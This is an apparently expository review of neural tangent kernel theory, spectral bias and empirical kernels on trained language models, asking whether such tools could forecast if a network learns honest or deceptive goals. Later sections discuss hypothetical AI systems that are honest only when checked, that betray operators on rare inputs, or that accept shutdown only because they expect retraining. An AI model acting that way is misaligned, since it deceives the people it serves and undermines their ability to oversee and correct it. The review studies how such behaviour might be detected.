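A learning curve shows how the error on new data falls as the number of training examples grows. For kernel regression, which predicts with the formula above, theorists can calculate it. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) derived an expression for the average error in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Averaged over possible training sets of n examples, the learned function contains the fraction

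nλ_i / (nλ_i + κ)

of the target's component along eigenfunction i. The threshold κ is the same for all eigenfunctions, and one can calculate it from the eigenvalues, the number of examples and any penalty on complexity. If κ happened to be 1 with 100 examples, the regression would recover 99% of a component with an eigenvalue of 1 but only half of one with an eigenvalue of 0.01.

How quickly the error falls therefore depends on the eigenvalues and on how the target divides among the eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues summarise this division as task-model alignment, the share of the target that lies in the first few eigenfunctions. They prove that if two targets are learned from the same inputs without noise, and one has the larger share however many eigenfunctions are counted, that target has the lower relative error for every number of examples.

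With the NTK of a two-layer network, telling handwritten 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, and the theory's predicted learning curves closely followed the measured averages over 50 trials. The two tasks had almost the same eigenvalues, but 0s and 1s were easier to tell apart because their labels lie more heavily in the top eigenfunctions. The theory's predictions were similarly good with a different kernel on all ten digits and on CIFAR-10. With noisy labels, it correctly predicted that adding examples can temporarily increase the error.

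Those experiments used kernel regression, but Canatar and colleagues also trained a neural network with 50,000 hidden units on 25-dimensional inputs and a linear target. Its error matched the theory until the number of examples was large enough for the network's finite width to matter. Because the target was linear, this is only modest evidence about networks on harder tasks.

The method also needs a lot of information. Canatar and colleagues computed the eigenfunctions numerically from the full dataset and used the correct labels to find the target's components. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) used much less information in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. They use the covariance of the inputs to find the main directions in which the data vary and the variance γ_i along each one. They then approximate the eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials,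 a standard family that begins with z and (z² − 1)/√2, where z is the position along one of these directions, measured in standard deviations.

The eigenvalue of each polynomial is approximately a coefficient c, which depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree, multiplied by the variance γ_i once for each time direction i appears in the leading term. Suppose one direction has a variance of 0.5 and another 0.01, with c = 1 for degree 1 and c = 0.2 for degree 2. The linear function of the low-variance direction has an eigenvalue of 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, while the quadratic function of the high-variance direction has one of 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, so the quadratic function is easier to learn despite its higher degree. Low degree is therefore an unreliable guide to ease of learning when the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

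Karkada and colleagues used this approximation to predict learning curves on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN (street numbers) and ImageNet. When the target was a Hermite polynomial, they could predict how many images kernel regression would need to reduce the squared error to 0.5, including the constant factors that such theories often leave out. For real labels, they also had to use the labels to estimate how the target splits into polynomials.

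The approximation requires the kernel's coefficients to fall quickly with degree and the data to be close enough to a normal distribution. For some kernels, including the NTK of ReLU networks, the data must also vary in many directions, so that inputs have roughly the same length. Breaking any one of these conditions usually made the approximation fail. It also became worse as the data became simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST digits to tables of numbers, so an approximation that works on complex photographs is not guaranteed to work on data that look easier.

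The most useful result for ordinary networks comes from Karkada and colleagues, who trained three-layer ReLU networks in a regime with feature learning, where the internal representations change during training. They trained each network on a single Hermite polynomial and measured how long the squared error took to fall to 0.1. The networks learned polynomials with larger eigenvalues faster, as predicted, but training time grew like 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, instead of the 1/λ expected for a fixed kernel. An eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore made learning about 10 times slower instead of 100 times.

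### Eigenfunctions from idealised data

Another way to avoid computing eigenfunctions on real data is to use eigenfunctions from artificial data. If inputs cover a sphere evenly, symmetry largely determines the eigenfunctions of many kernels. Lavie and Ringel (2024) show in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* that these idealised eigenfunctions still carry information about regression on real inputs, and prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn one. The bound is inversely proportional to the eigenfunction's idealised eigenvalue, with a correction for how large the eigenfunction and the target are on the real data.

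To test this, Lavie and Ringel reduced the images in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST to 18 dimensions, which kept about 80% of the variance, and rescaled them to lie on a sphere. The targets were random linear, quadratic and quartic functions. Kernel regression learned the linear function first on all three datasets, and in most cases the theory gave a good estimate of how many examples each function needed. The theory estimates when learning starts. With many examples, the underlying bound on how much of a function the regression can recover exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits anything.

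These tests show that the order of learning for data on a perfect sphere also holds for photographs of clothes and animals, after considerable preparation of the data. The targets were random polynomials, so the tests do not show that a meaningful category such as "animal" is close to any of the idealised eigenfunctions.

Lavie and Ringel's approach also helps to separate fitting a rule from learning it. Suppose the target is the parity of an even number of bits, and all the bits within each training example are equal. The parity is then the same in every example, so a constant function fits the data. Lavie and Ringel judge the learned function on an idealised distribution that covers all combinations of bits, where the constant function fails. They show that learning parity in this stronger sense takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of bits, whatever distribution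 of bit strings the training data come from.

Lavie and Ringel apply the same method to a transformer that must copy the previous token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. In the kernel regime, the transformer needs at least on the order of σ²LV training examples, where L is the length of the text in tokens, V is the vocabulary size and σ² is a penalty on complexity. With L = 8,192 and V = 65,536, LV is about half a billion. They compare this with earlier experiments in which language models needed roughly a billion tokens to acquire induction heads, components that continue repeated sequences and depend on this kind of copying.

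The comparison is suggestive but loose. The theoretical estimate is in whole sequences of text, while the experimental results are in tokens, and the estimate scales with σ², a value the user has to supply. The experiments also kept the vocabulary and text length constant, so they could not test whether the requirement grows with LV.

### Ranking tasks for ordinary networks

Most of these results concern kernel regression or very wide networks. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) tested the kernel on networks of ordinary size in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* The score yᵀK⁻¹y is hard to estimate because the smallest eigenvalues of K affect it most, so they used the alignment yᵀKy (averaged over pairs of inputs), which needs no inverse. Higher alignment indicates that a rule is easier to learn. In the lion example, the alignment summed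 over all pairs is 3.8 for the background rule and 1.8 for the animal rule, so both measures rank the background rule as easier.

The two measures can disagree. For labels of ±1 on n inputs, the score is at least n² divided by the summed alignment, so poor alignment guarantees a bad score. A labelling with good alignment can still score badly if a small part of it lies along a pattern with a tiny eigenvalue.

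In the first experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the images from CIFAR-10 but replaced the labels. They computed the eigenfunctions of a network's initial kernel and labelled each image by the sign of one of them. This produced a series of tasks that were steadily harder for the kernel. They then trained networks of several sizes on each task, along with their linearised versions. Both were less accurate on new images when the eigenvalue was smaller. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, also took more training steps to fit the harder labels and moved its weights further from their starting point.

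The second experiment used artificial data that a straight boundary could separate, and the boundary's direction differed between tasks. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, find some directions much easier to learn than others. Ranking the directions by the initial kernel's alignment with each task's labels gave an order compatible with the networks' performance. The alignment can forecast difficulty before training because computing it requires only the untrained network and the proposed labels. Many theoretical kernels, by contrast, treat all input directions alike.

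However, the kernel did not predict how accurate the networks would be. On the eigenfunction tasks, the linearised models were much more accurate than the real networks. On the tasks with straight boundaries, the real networks were much more accurate, even though the same tasks were harder for both. Some networks also had a large advantage over their linearised versions at separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, but mostly with larger training sets.

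So alignment can support the claim that one labelling is harder than another for a given network and set of inputs. It cannot give the accuracy on either, and the evidence for the ranking covers only the kinds of task that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tried. Their experiments also don't show which of two labellings a network would generalise to when both fit the training data, because the networks learned each labelling separately.

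The gaps in performance arise because training changes the kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the kernel's alignment with the training labels grew much more than its alignment with other functions, which lets a network fit its labels much faster than its linearised version can. They also trained a ResNet-18 on labels from the 400th eigenfunction and built a linearised model from the trained network's kernel. This model fitted the training labels faster than one built from the initial kernel, but was much less accurate on new images. On the five-against-five task, however, the change in the kernel greatly improved some networks' accuracy.

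## Why frequency and kernels do not reach concepts such as deception

In 2022, participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, working under John Wentworth, set out to describe what we could learn from kernels about a network's goals. In their write-up, *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, they start from CoinRun and look for a definition of simplicity that would show which of the two goals a network will learn. They considered the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to rules with shorter programs, but rejected program length as the definition, using parity as the counterexample.

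The proposed alternative is to write down several possible sets of test labels and see which has the highest probability under the kernel's prior. For CoinRun, this would mean scoring the labels each goal implies on levels where the coin has moved.

The group did not go on to do this. They thought we could learn "not too much" about alignment from the theory, because the "key problem is abstraction". They found it very hard to express a question such as "is this network deceptive?" in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which in their example were mostly sine waves. The word "abstraction" covers at least four separate difficulties, some much more serious than others.

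### A test on five points

The method also has to work on simple curves before anyone can trust it with goals. In the comments, one of the group reported further tests. A three-layer ReLU network trained on five points tended to learn a curve with two odd bumps, one on either side of zero, and the tests checked whether the kernel's prior would predict them. At one bump, the prior favoured a higher test point over a lower one. But the probability kept rising as the point moved up, until about y = 3, and the trained network's curve had no such spike. At the other bump, by far the most probable test point lay in the opposite direction from the bump.

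The author had tried only a few test points before publishing, and now suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or an error in the code. An error seems likely, because the most probable value under the prior, given the training labels, is the prediction of kernel regression. Elsewhere in the comments, the group describes yᵀKy as roughly the negative log probability of a labelling, but the correct expression has K⁻¹ in place of K. That mistake can reverse a prediction. In the lion example, the correct formula gives the lion in snow an output of −0.56, while the value that minimises yᵀKy is +0.5. This is only a guess at what went wrong, and the code may contain the right formula. The tests are weak evidence against the theory, but the recipe still has no clear success, even on one-dimensional data.

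### Frequency depends on the coordinates

Symmetry is a better explanation for why the eigenfunctions were sine waves than one commenter's suggestion that the group had trained on a sine wave. The labels play no part in computing eigenfunctions. The inputs were evenly spaced. Suppose that shifting every input by one place, with the last one wrapping round to the first, leaves all the similarities unchanged. Then shifting an eigenvector by one place gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Waves meet this requirement because a shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency.

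Inputs without this symmetry have other eigenfunctions, so the problem with sine waves is partly due to the example. But these other eigenfunctions don't get us much closer to deception. The polynomials that Karkada and colleagues used for photographs are no easier to connect with "animal" than sine waves are, and connecting them with "deceptive" is harder still.

The more basic problem, already visible in Rahaman and colleagues' flower experiments, is that a function has a frequency only relative to some coordinates. Consider "be honest when checked" for yes-or-no questions. Let h be the honest answer and g the answer that would be best received, both written as ±1, and let c be +1 if somebody can check the answer and −1 if nobody can. The rule is then

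½(1 + c)h + ½(1 − c)g.

Suppose the network receives h and g as inputs but must compute c, the parity of ten other input bits. In terms of the raw inputs, c has degree 10 and the rule has degree 11. If an earlier layer has already computed c and passes it on as a single coordinate, c has degree 1 and the rule has degree 2, although the rule gives the same answers in both cases.

The choice of coordinates can greatly affect how easy the rule is to learn. With 30 bits, the minimum squared size of the output weights in Abbe and colleagues' simplified network is of order 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, when the cue is expressed in raw coordinates, but about 30 when the cue is itself a coordinate.

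Parity is an extreme case, and a real cue would more likely be some combination of words. A pre-trained model may already compute many such combinations, so a rule that looks complicated in the raw text could be simple in the model's internal representation. The same is true of honest rules, so this favours neither honesty nor deception. Teney and colleagues also argue that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which need not be low, so a less complex rule may not be easier to learn.

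It might seem possible to work up from parts, by showing that a concept consists of low-frequency pieces and concluding that the whole has a low frequency. This does not work. Ten single bits each have degree 1, yet their product is the parity of ten bits. For a continuous example, take the function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. It has a single peak. Feed its output back into it until it has been applied ten times, and the result has 512 peaks. Things can also go the other way, since parity multiplied by itself is constant. An argument that deception takes many steps, or few, therefore tells us nothing definite about its frequency. (Some arguments that networks are unlikely to learn scheming need exactly this link.)

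Frequency is still usable if a researcher specifies the representation. They could treat a middle layer's activations as the coordinates and measure how quickly the output varies with them. The result would describe only the later layers, and the representation is itself learned during training. The method could therefore help forecast the effects of fine-tuning, but it could not forecast from the untrained network what full training will produce.

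### A fixed kernel learns no features

A theory of learned goals must therefore explain how representations form. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (GP stands for Gaussian process), an essay from the same online community, argues that kernel models do not explain this. In particular, units inside such a model cannot come to represent curves, elements of grammar or cats.

Suppose a very wide network has N units in its last hidden layer, and its output is the sum of v_i h_i(x) divided by √N, where h_i(x) is the signal from unit i and v_i is a weight of ordinary size. The output's sensitivity to each signal is about 1/√N, so training also changes each signal by about 1/√N. All N changes push the output in the desired direction, so together they move it by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With a million units, the output can change completely while each unit's signal changes by about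 0.001.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) considers all the ways that the initial weights, the multipliers on the weights and the learning rate of a fully connected network can scale as powers of its width. Some scalings make the signals grow without bound, and others leave the function unchanged by training. The paper proves that under every other scaling, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The default scaling in the software library PyTorch leads to a fixed kernel once the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable.

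Yang and Hu also tested the kernel and feature-learning limits on two tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, a method that represents each word by a list of numbers so that similar words get similar lists. The kernel network's lists were essentially random, while feature learning separated American cities from states. In the second task, the network practised on some handwritten characters, then saw one example each of five others and had to recognise new examples of those five. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The kernel limit of a linear network reached 41.68%, while an ordinary linear network with just eight hidden units reached 64.54%. Yang and Hu used very simple networks because the feature-learning limit takes far more computation for realistic ones, so the experiments are better evidence that the difference exists than of how large it is in modern models.

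### What this means for pre-training

In the kernel limit, fine-tuning a network that already computes a function f0 gives

f(x) = f0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f0(X)).

Pre-training changes f0, the starting point, but not K.

The lion in snow shows how limiting this is. As before, its similarity is 0.8 to the husky in snow and 0.3 to the lion in grass. Suppose a pre-trained network outputs −1 for the husky and +1 for both lions. Fine-tuning it on the husky and the lion in grass with the same labels changes nothing, because its outputs already match them. The lion in snow stays at +1, so pre-training has helped so far.

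If the labels are reversed, so that huskies are +1 and lions are −1, kernel regression without pre-training gives the lion in snow an output of +0.56, which has the wrong sign. With pre-training it gives 1 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 2.22 ≈ 2.11, which is much further from the correct value of −1. Learning exactly the right distinction therefore made the network's answer less accurate. A network with a unit that responds to lions would only have to reverse one weight to fit the new labels.

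A model that learns during pre-training to represent what is true could use that representation in many ways during fine-tuning, including honest and dishonest ones. A fixed kernel cannot reuse a learned representation in this way.

Wentworth disputed the essay's conclusion in its comments. After checking the proof in the original NTK paper, he accepted that single units do not change in the limit, but pointed out that useful features are often combinations of many units. The essay's author agreed that a few combinations do change, such as the one the output uses, and withdrew the claim that kernel models cannot transfer anything. The author instead claimed that they transfer the minimum possible, because what they carry over helps only if the old outputs correlate with the new labels in the same way.

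Wentworth also thought that feature learning did not matter greatly, because kernels performed so similarly to networks. The essay's author replied by citing a study that solved the kernel problem for finite-width networks. The kernel solution was less accurate than ordinary training by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. Extra width narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wentworth said that this moved him moderately towards the essay's view. The gap was larger on harder tasks, as we would expect if they require more feature learning, though this could have other causes.

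### Two recent defences of the kernel

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the claim that nothing inside a kernel-like network changes. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on text and measured how far its last hidden layer moved. The total distance was 4.9 with 10,000 units per layer and 10.6 with 30,000. The largest change in any one unit averaged about 0.10 and 0.14, respectively. They conclude that the layer as a whole moves even though single units barely do.

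This is compatible with the kernel limit, because N changes of size 1/√N have a combined length of about 1. However, the largest single change grew with width in these two runs, so they do not show it vanishing. Transfer depends on whether the kernel changes, and in the infinite-width limit it does not.

St-Arnaud and colleagues make a stronger objection to Yang and Hu's Word2Vec test. Each word entered the network as a list of zeros with a single 1, and the network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so different words necessarily started with unrelated features. With ReLU units and a second hidden layer, different words start out correlated. But the formula St-Arnaud and colleagues use gives every pair of different words the same correlation at that layer, 1/π, or about 0.32, so "king" is no closer to "queen" than to "gravel". Changing the network in this way removes a special feature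 of the proof, but the kernel still contains no information about meaning.

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) instead accepts that the features are frozen but argues that this is harmless. An infinitely wide network contains every feature its units can express, so the last layer can "learn" a feature by giving more weight to the units that already express it. Sernau proves that adjusting the last layer can reproduce the effect of any change to the frozen part, provided the random units cover all possible settings.

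To test this, Sernau trained six-layer transformers on web text, replacing their fully connected blocks with several alternatives. The standard kernel version did worse than an ordinary block with a frozen first layer. Neither can learn features in that block, so the lack of feature learning cannot fully explain the kernel's worse performance. A kernel that imitated Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, closely matched the block with the frozen layer. Sernau calls the experiments "cursory" and leaves to future work whether such a kernel can match a block with all layers trained.

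The theorem concerns what a network can express, whereas inductive bias is about what it learns from limited data. In the discussion of *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the author accepts that a car detector probably exists somewhere in a large enough random network, but it would be so rare among the other units that its effect on learning would be negligible. Sernau's result does not answer this, because training the last layer to pick out the useful units may take a huge amount of data.

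### Must a theory of generalisation explain features?

A different reply, raised under *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, is that none of this should matter, because a prior that generalised exactly as networks do would be a useful theory even if nothing in it corresponded to a neuron. Solomonoff induction, for example, is an ideal learner by some standards but does not learn features in this sense. The response was that useful internal features are part of why networks generalise well, so any prior that matched networks' generalisation would have to account for those features at least implicitly.

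A small change to the lion example gives an example of such a prior. Suppose we give equal probability to two kernels. In the first, which is the kernel from before, the lion in snow is more similar to the husky in snow than to the other lion. The second swaps these two similarities. If the labels for the three images follow the animal, the odds become about 36 to 1 in favour of the second kernel. Reversing all the labels gives the same odds. A new task would then begin with similarities based mainly on animals, whichever animal gets the positive label. A single Gaussian process could not learn from labels that background is irrelevant, because its similarities after seeing data depend on which inputs were in the data but not on their labels.

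The reply is correct in principle, because this prior transfers what matters and contains no neurons. But it does not hold for the NTK, which is a single fixed kernel. The mixture also worked only because somebody had thought of both kernels beforehand, and nobody has a list of the possible representations for a language model.

### One concept covers many functions

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* asks whether one could prove that a network is very unlikely to learn any algorithm from the set of bounded tree searches, i.e. programs that look ahead through a limited number of possible moves. A similar result for deception would concern the probability

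P(deceptive | data) = Σ_{f ∈ D} P(f | data),

where D is the set of all deceptive functions. The kernel's score compares individual labellings, and the most probable labelling can be honest even when most of the probability lies elsewhere.

Twenty yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can check have 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of answers. For a system with definite beliefs, only one of those sets is completely honest. Even if that set were 1,000 times as probable as any other, its total probability would be about 0.1%. The remaining 99.9% would include many sets with a few random slips and some that consistently match what people want to hear, and the scores do not distinguish between these two kinds.

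Showing that honesty is simple would also not be enough, because honesty could be simple and still be improbable. In the comments on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, the author distinguishes the claim that every function occupying a large share of weight space is simple from the claim that every simple function occupies a large share. The available proofs establish the first claim, which is much easier to prove.

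However, kernels can also give the probability of a whole set of functions. Where the Bayesian reading holds, the 16% chance of classifying the lion in snow correctly is the total probability of the infinitely many functions with a positive output on that image. For a more complicated set, a researcher could draw functions at random from the posterior and count how many belong to it. If none of 3,000 independent draws were deceptive, we could be 95% confident that the probability of drawing a deceptive function was below about 0.1%.

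So a test that recognises a deceptive function is enough, and nobody needs a list of them. With real networks, each draw might require a complete training run, which is practical for small models but not for large ones. The test is easy if outputs on known inputs define the set. It is not easy for tree search, because a large enough table of stored moves would give the same outputs without searching.

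### Rare situations and reasons

The test is hard to write for deception because much depends on situations that training does not cover. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* notes that scheming and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) are difficult to select against by looking at behaviour. Its fallback is the hope that language models innately tend to learn aligned policies over misaligned ones. A measure of inductive bias would be most useful here, because behaviour in training helps least.

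Frequency is particularly unsuited to detecting rare behavior. Suppose two systems answer every question with ±1 and disagree on one input in a million. Their average squared difference is 4 × 10⁻⁶, which equals the total squared difference between their Fourier coefficients if those are computed over the same inputs. Their frequency profiles are therefore almost identical, even if one system betrays its operators on the inputs where they disagree. The kernel's score can differ more between the two systems, but only because of tiny eigenvalues, which also make the score hard to estimate.

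Corrigibility also depends on why a system behaves as it does. One system might accept being shut down because it defers to its operators, and another because it expects them to retrain it if it resists. Both behave well in training, but much of the difference between them would show in how they behave in other situations, such as one where the operators can no longer retrain the system. If someone describes such a situation, researchers can use the kernel to score what each system would do in it, but the kernel does not help them find situations that nobody has thought of.

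A correct forecast of a network's behaviour would still not reveal the reason for it. Models that reason over logical formulas predict some human behaviour well, and researchers have taken this as evidence that human thought uses similar formulas. The 2023 commentary *On the hazards of relating representations and inductive biases* objects that this infers how the mind represents things from what it tends to conclude, which are different levels of analysis. The same caution seems right for networks. A prior that correctly forecasts "accepts shutdown" in every situation we can describe would be very valuable, but it would not show whether the network has anything like deference inside it.

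### Comparing examples instead of naming concepts

The most practical suggestion in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* is to compare examples directly, as with the lion in the snow, without expressing "lion" as a combination of eigenfunctions.

We could try the same with honesty. The training examples would be questions whose answers somebody can check, labelled with the correct answers, and the new input would be a question whose answer nobody can check. Kernel regression would then forecast the system's answer from the new question's similarity to the training questions, without a formula for deception. But to judge whether that answer is honest, we would also need to know what the system believes, and the question would have to be a realistic example of the situation we are worried about.

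The kernel also has to capture similarity in meaning, which an untrained network's kernel does not. The network's random weights treat all words alike, apart from chance, so consistently replacing one word with another throughout the data would leave the kernel the same on average. "An auditor will review this" and "someone is going to check it" mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common, so the kernel can reflect their similarity only after training.

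This suggests computing the kernel after pre-training, when the network's gradients reflect what it has learned about language. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes the NTK as the only current theory that gives an explicit formula for the function a network learns. But the proof applies to networks much wider than they are deep, with the kernel evaluated at initialisation, so experiments are needed to test whether the formula still predicts anything with a trained network's kernel.

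## Kernels computed on trained networks

The definition of the NTK does not require random weights. We can evaluate the same dot product of gradients at the weights θ* that training has reached:

K(x, x') = ∇f(x; θ*) · ∇f(x'; θ*).

This is the empirical NTK. It depends on the labels because they influenced θ* during training. The kernel at initialisation does not depend on them, as *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) points out.

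The proof behind kernel regression does not cover trained weights, so experiments are needed to test whether a kernel computed after pre-training predicts what fine-tuning will do.

### From gradients to features

To compute the kernel, a researcher finds the gradient for each of N inputs and takes the dot product of every pair of gradients. The resulting matrix can be used for kernel regression, as before.

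The researcher can also compare the matrix's eigenvectors with known features. Each eigenvector is a list of N numbers, one per input. A feature, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, gives another such list, so the researcher can easily measure how well the two match. An eigenvector v also gives any new input x the score Σ_i v_i K(x_i, x).

Computing and storing the gradients is a serious problem, because a language model has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary, and each output has its own gradient. With 1,000 inputs, 100 million weights and just 100 outputs, the gradients contain 10^13 numbers and take up about 40,000 gigabytes.

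One shortcut is to take a single gradient of the sum of the outputs. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2023) proves that this converges to the true kernel at initialisation. Trained networks require separate evidence. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradients of different outputs were nearly orthogonal, with similarities below 0.02, and that the shortcut preserves the relative sizes of the kernel's values. Low similarity is not quite enough, because the unwanted terms that compare different outputs far outnumber the terms that compare an output with itself, and so must also largely cancel.

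Researchers can also take gradients for fewer weights. Wang and colleagues took them only for the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model's frozen weights and trains. For an eight-billion-weight Llama model, this shortened each gradient to about 0.5% of its full length. They compressed the gradients further by random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. Researchers can also use Lanczos iteration, which finds the top eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying the kernel by a vector, without storing the whole matrix.

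These savings can make computing the kernel much faster than training. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) computed a kernel from 32 Yelp reviews in 245 seconds, while fine-tuning on the full dataset took nearly 13 hours.

### Forecasting fine-tuning

The idea of replacing fine-tuning with kernel regression came from image recognition, where Wei and colleagues had come within six percentage points of fine-tuning's accuracy on several tasks. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues applied it to language in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They used RoBERTa-base, a model pre-trained to fill in blanks in text, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They usually added a prompt to the text. A film review, for example, might be followed by "It was" and a blank, and the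 classification depended on whether the model gave "great" or "terrible" the higher probability.

With 64 examples per label, kernel regression classified 89.2% of the reviews in one dataset correctly, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning. The gap was much larger for sorting questions by type, where kernel regression scored 77.8% and fine-tuning scored 93.2%. Kernel regression consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks.

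Malladi and colleagues checked two further conditions, because fine-tuning and kernel regression can reach similar accuracy without working the same way. The linearised network had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to stay roughly the same. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and the kernel threshold looks lenient. It allowed a relative distance of up to 2 between the kernels before and after fine-tuning, although at a distance of 1 typical entries would already have changed by about their own size.

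On some tasks, removing the prompt widened the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning from at most 3 points to as much as 16. Malladi and colleagues explain this by treating a well-prompted task as a special case of pre-training. They assume that an infinitely wide pre-trained model would already solve such a task, and prove that fine-tuning would then change the model so little that the kernel stays fixed. The prompt for the question-sorting task was only a colon, which gave the model little indication of what to do.

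So we should trust the kernel most when fine-tuning brings out something the model can nearly do already. Honesty may well be an example, if the model can already predict what an honest person would answer. But such a model can probably also predict which answer an evaluator would like best.

The appropriate kernel also depends on the optimiser, which for language models is usually Adam. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for the early part of training with Adam, when its updates depend mostly on the sign of each gradient component. They also cite a result that no kernel can describe training with Adam in general when batches are large, for example late in training. A kernel forecast is therefore better justified for a brief fine-tuning run than for a long one.

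Later work has tested larger models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on financial sentiment and found that the kernel changed in size but hardly at all in direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. They used the kernel to select 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from a specialised field. This raised the Llama model's average score by 8.7 points, against 0.8 from the specialised examples alone. (Randomly chosen general examples helped as well.)

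However, the cosine mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues. If we change the similarity in the earlier kernel for two examples from 0.99 to 1, the kernel no longer distinguishes them, yet its cosine with the original is 0.99999. A distinction that matters only in rare situations could therefore change completely with little effect on the cosine.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues instead tried to keep fine-tuning close to the kernel description by penalising distance from the pre-trained weights. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise grammatical sentences, a moderate penalty reduced the gap between the fine-tuned and linearised outputs from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. A penalty five times as strong reduced the gap only to 1.06, and accuracy fell to about 75%. On film reviews, a very weak penalty gave a larger gap than no penalty.

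They also tried to predict accuracy from the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest (with a small constant added to both). For one choice of weights to train, the ratio ranked four datasets correctly. But on one set of film reviews, it varied from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They attribute this to not changing the constant with the choice of weights.

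These tests measured average performance on standard tasks, or how much the kernel or the outputs changed. They did not compare the kernel's predictions with how a fine-tuned model behaves on inputs where two candidate generalisations imply different behaviour, which are the inputs that matter for studying goals.

### Matching eigenvectors to features

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) asked whether the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that a network uses. The networks did not meet the conditions of the NTK proofs, so Lin presents the match as a conjecture to test experimentally.

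The first network learned addition modulo 29, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 20 + 15 = 6. It had one hidden layer and trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs (a, b). Some time after it fit the training pairs perfectly, its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from 0% to 100%, a phenomenon known as grokking. Earlier research had worked out the algorithm such a network learns, which represents a and b by waves such as cos(2πka/29), then combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. Each of the four families (waves in a, b, a + b and a − b) contains 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies.

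The trained network's kernel had 56 large eigenvalues, then a sharp drop, then 56 more and another drop. Lin measured how well a block of eigenvectors matched a family of waves by adding up the squared dot products between them. A perfect match would score 28, and random vectors scored about 1.8. The top block scored 27.54 for the waves in a, and the next block scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b.

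Lin found the match with waves in a and b before training as well, so it is not evidence of learning. It comes from a symmetry in the data, much like the sine waves in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*. The match with waves in a + b was weak at the start and grew during training, fastest around the onset of grokking.

A transformer provided a stricter test because it uses waves at only a few frequencies, which depend on its random initial weights. In the main run, it used two frequencies. Lin computed a separate kernel for each of several groups of weights, and small sets of leading eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 for waves at those frequencies. Repeat runs gave weaker matches when the transformer had not fully learned the task. In one run with 67% accuracy on unseen sums, the leading eigenvectors of the final layer's kernel scored 4.36 out of 8 for waves in a + b. Lin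 used the number of frequencies to decide how many eigenvectors to inspect, and researchers have no comparable known solution to check against for honesty.

For this transformer's final layer, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs' activations, the internal signals that enter the layer. In earlier layers, the kernel multiplies the dot product by a second measure of similarity, based on how changes in the layer's output would affect the network's answer. Principal component analysis (PCA) is therefore a natural comparison, since it finds the directions in which the activations vary most and ignores their effect on the answer.

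Lin made this comparison on Gemma-3-270M, a small pre-trained language model, using 1,024 passages from a collection of simple children's stories. An automatic grammar tool labelled the next word in each passage, producing 14 features such as "noun", "plural" and "past tense". For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for one weight matrix, and the top 25 PCA directions of the activations.

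Half of the passages were used to pick the best direction for each feature, and the other half to score it. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the feature ranks above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Feature of the next word | Empirical NTK | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
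| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel had a small but fairly consistent advantage. It did better on 13 of the 14 features, and its average lead across all 14 was about 0.03. In three repeats with newly drawn passages, it did better in 36 of 41 comparisons.

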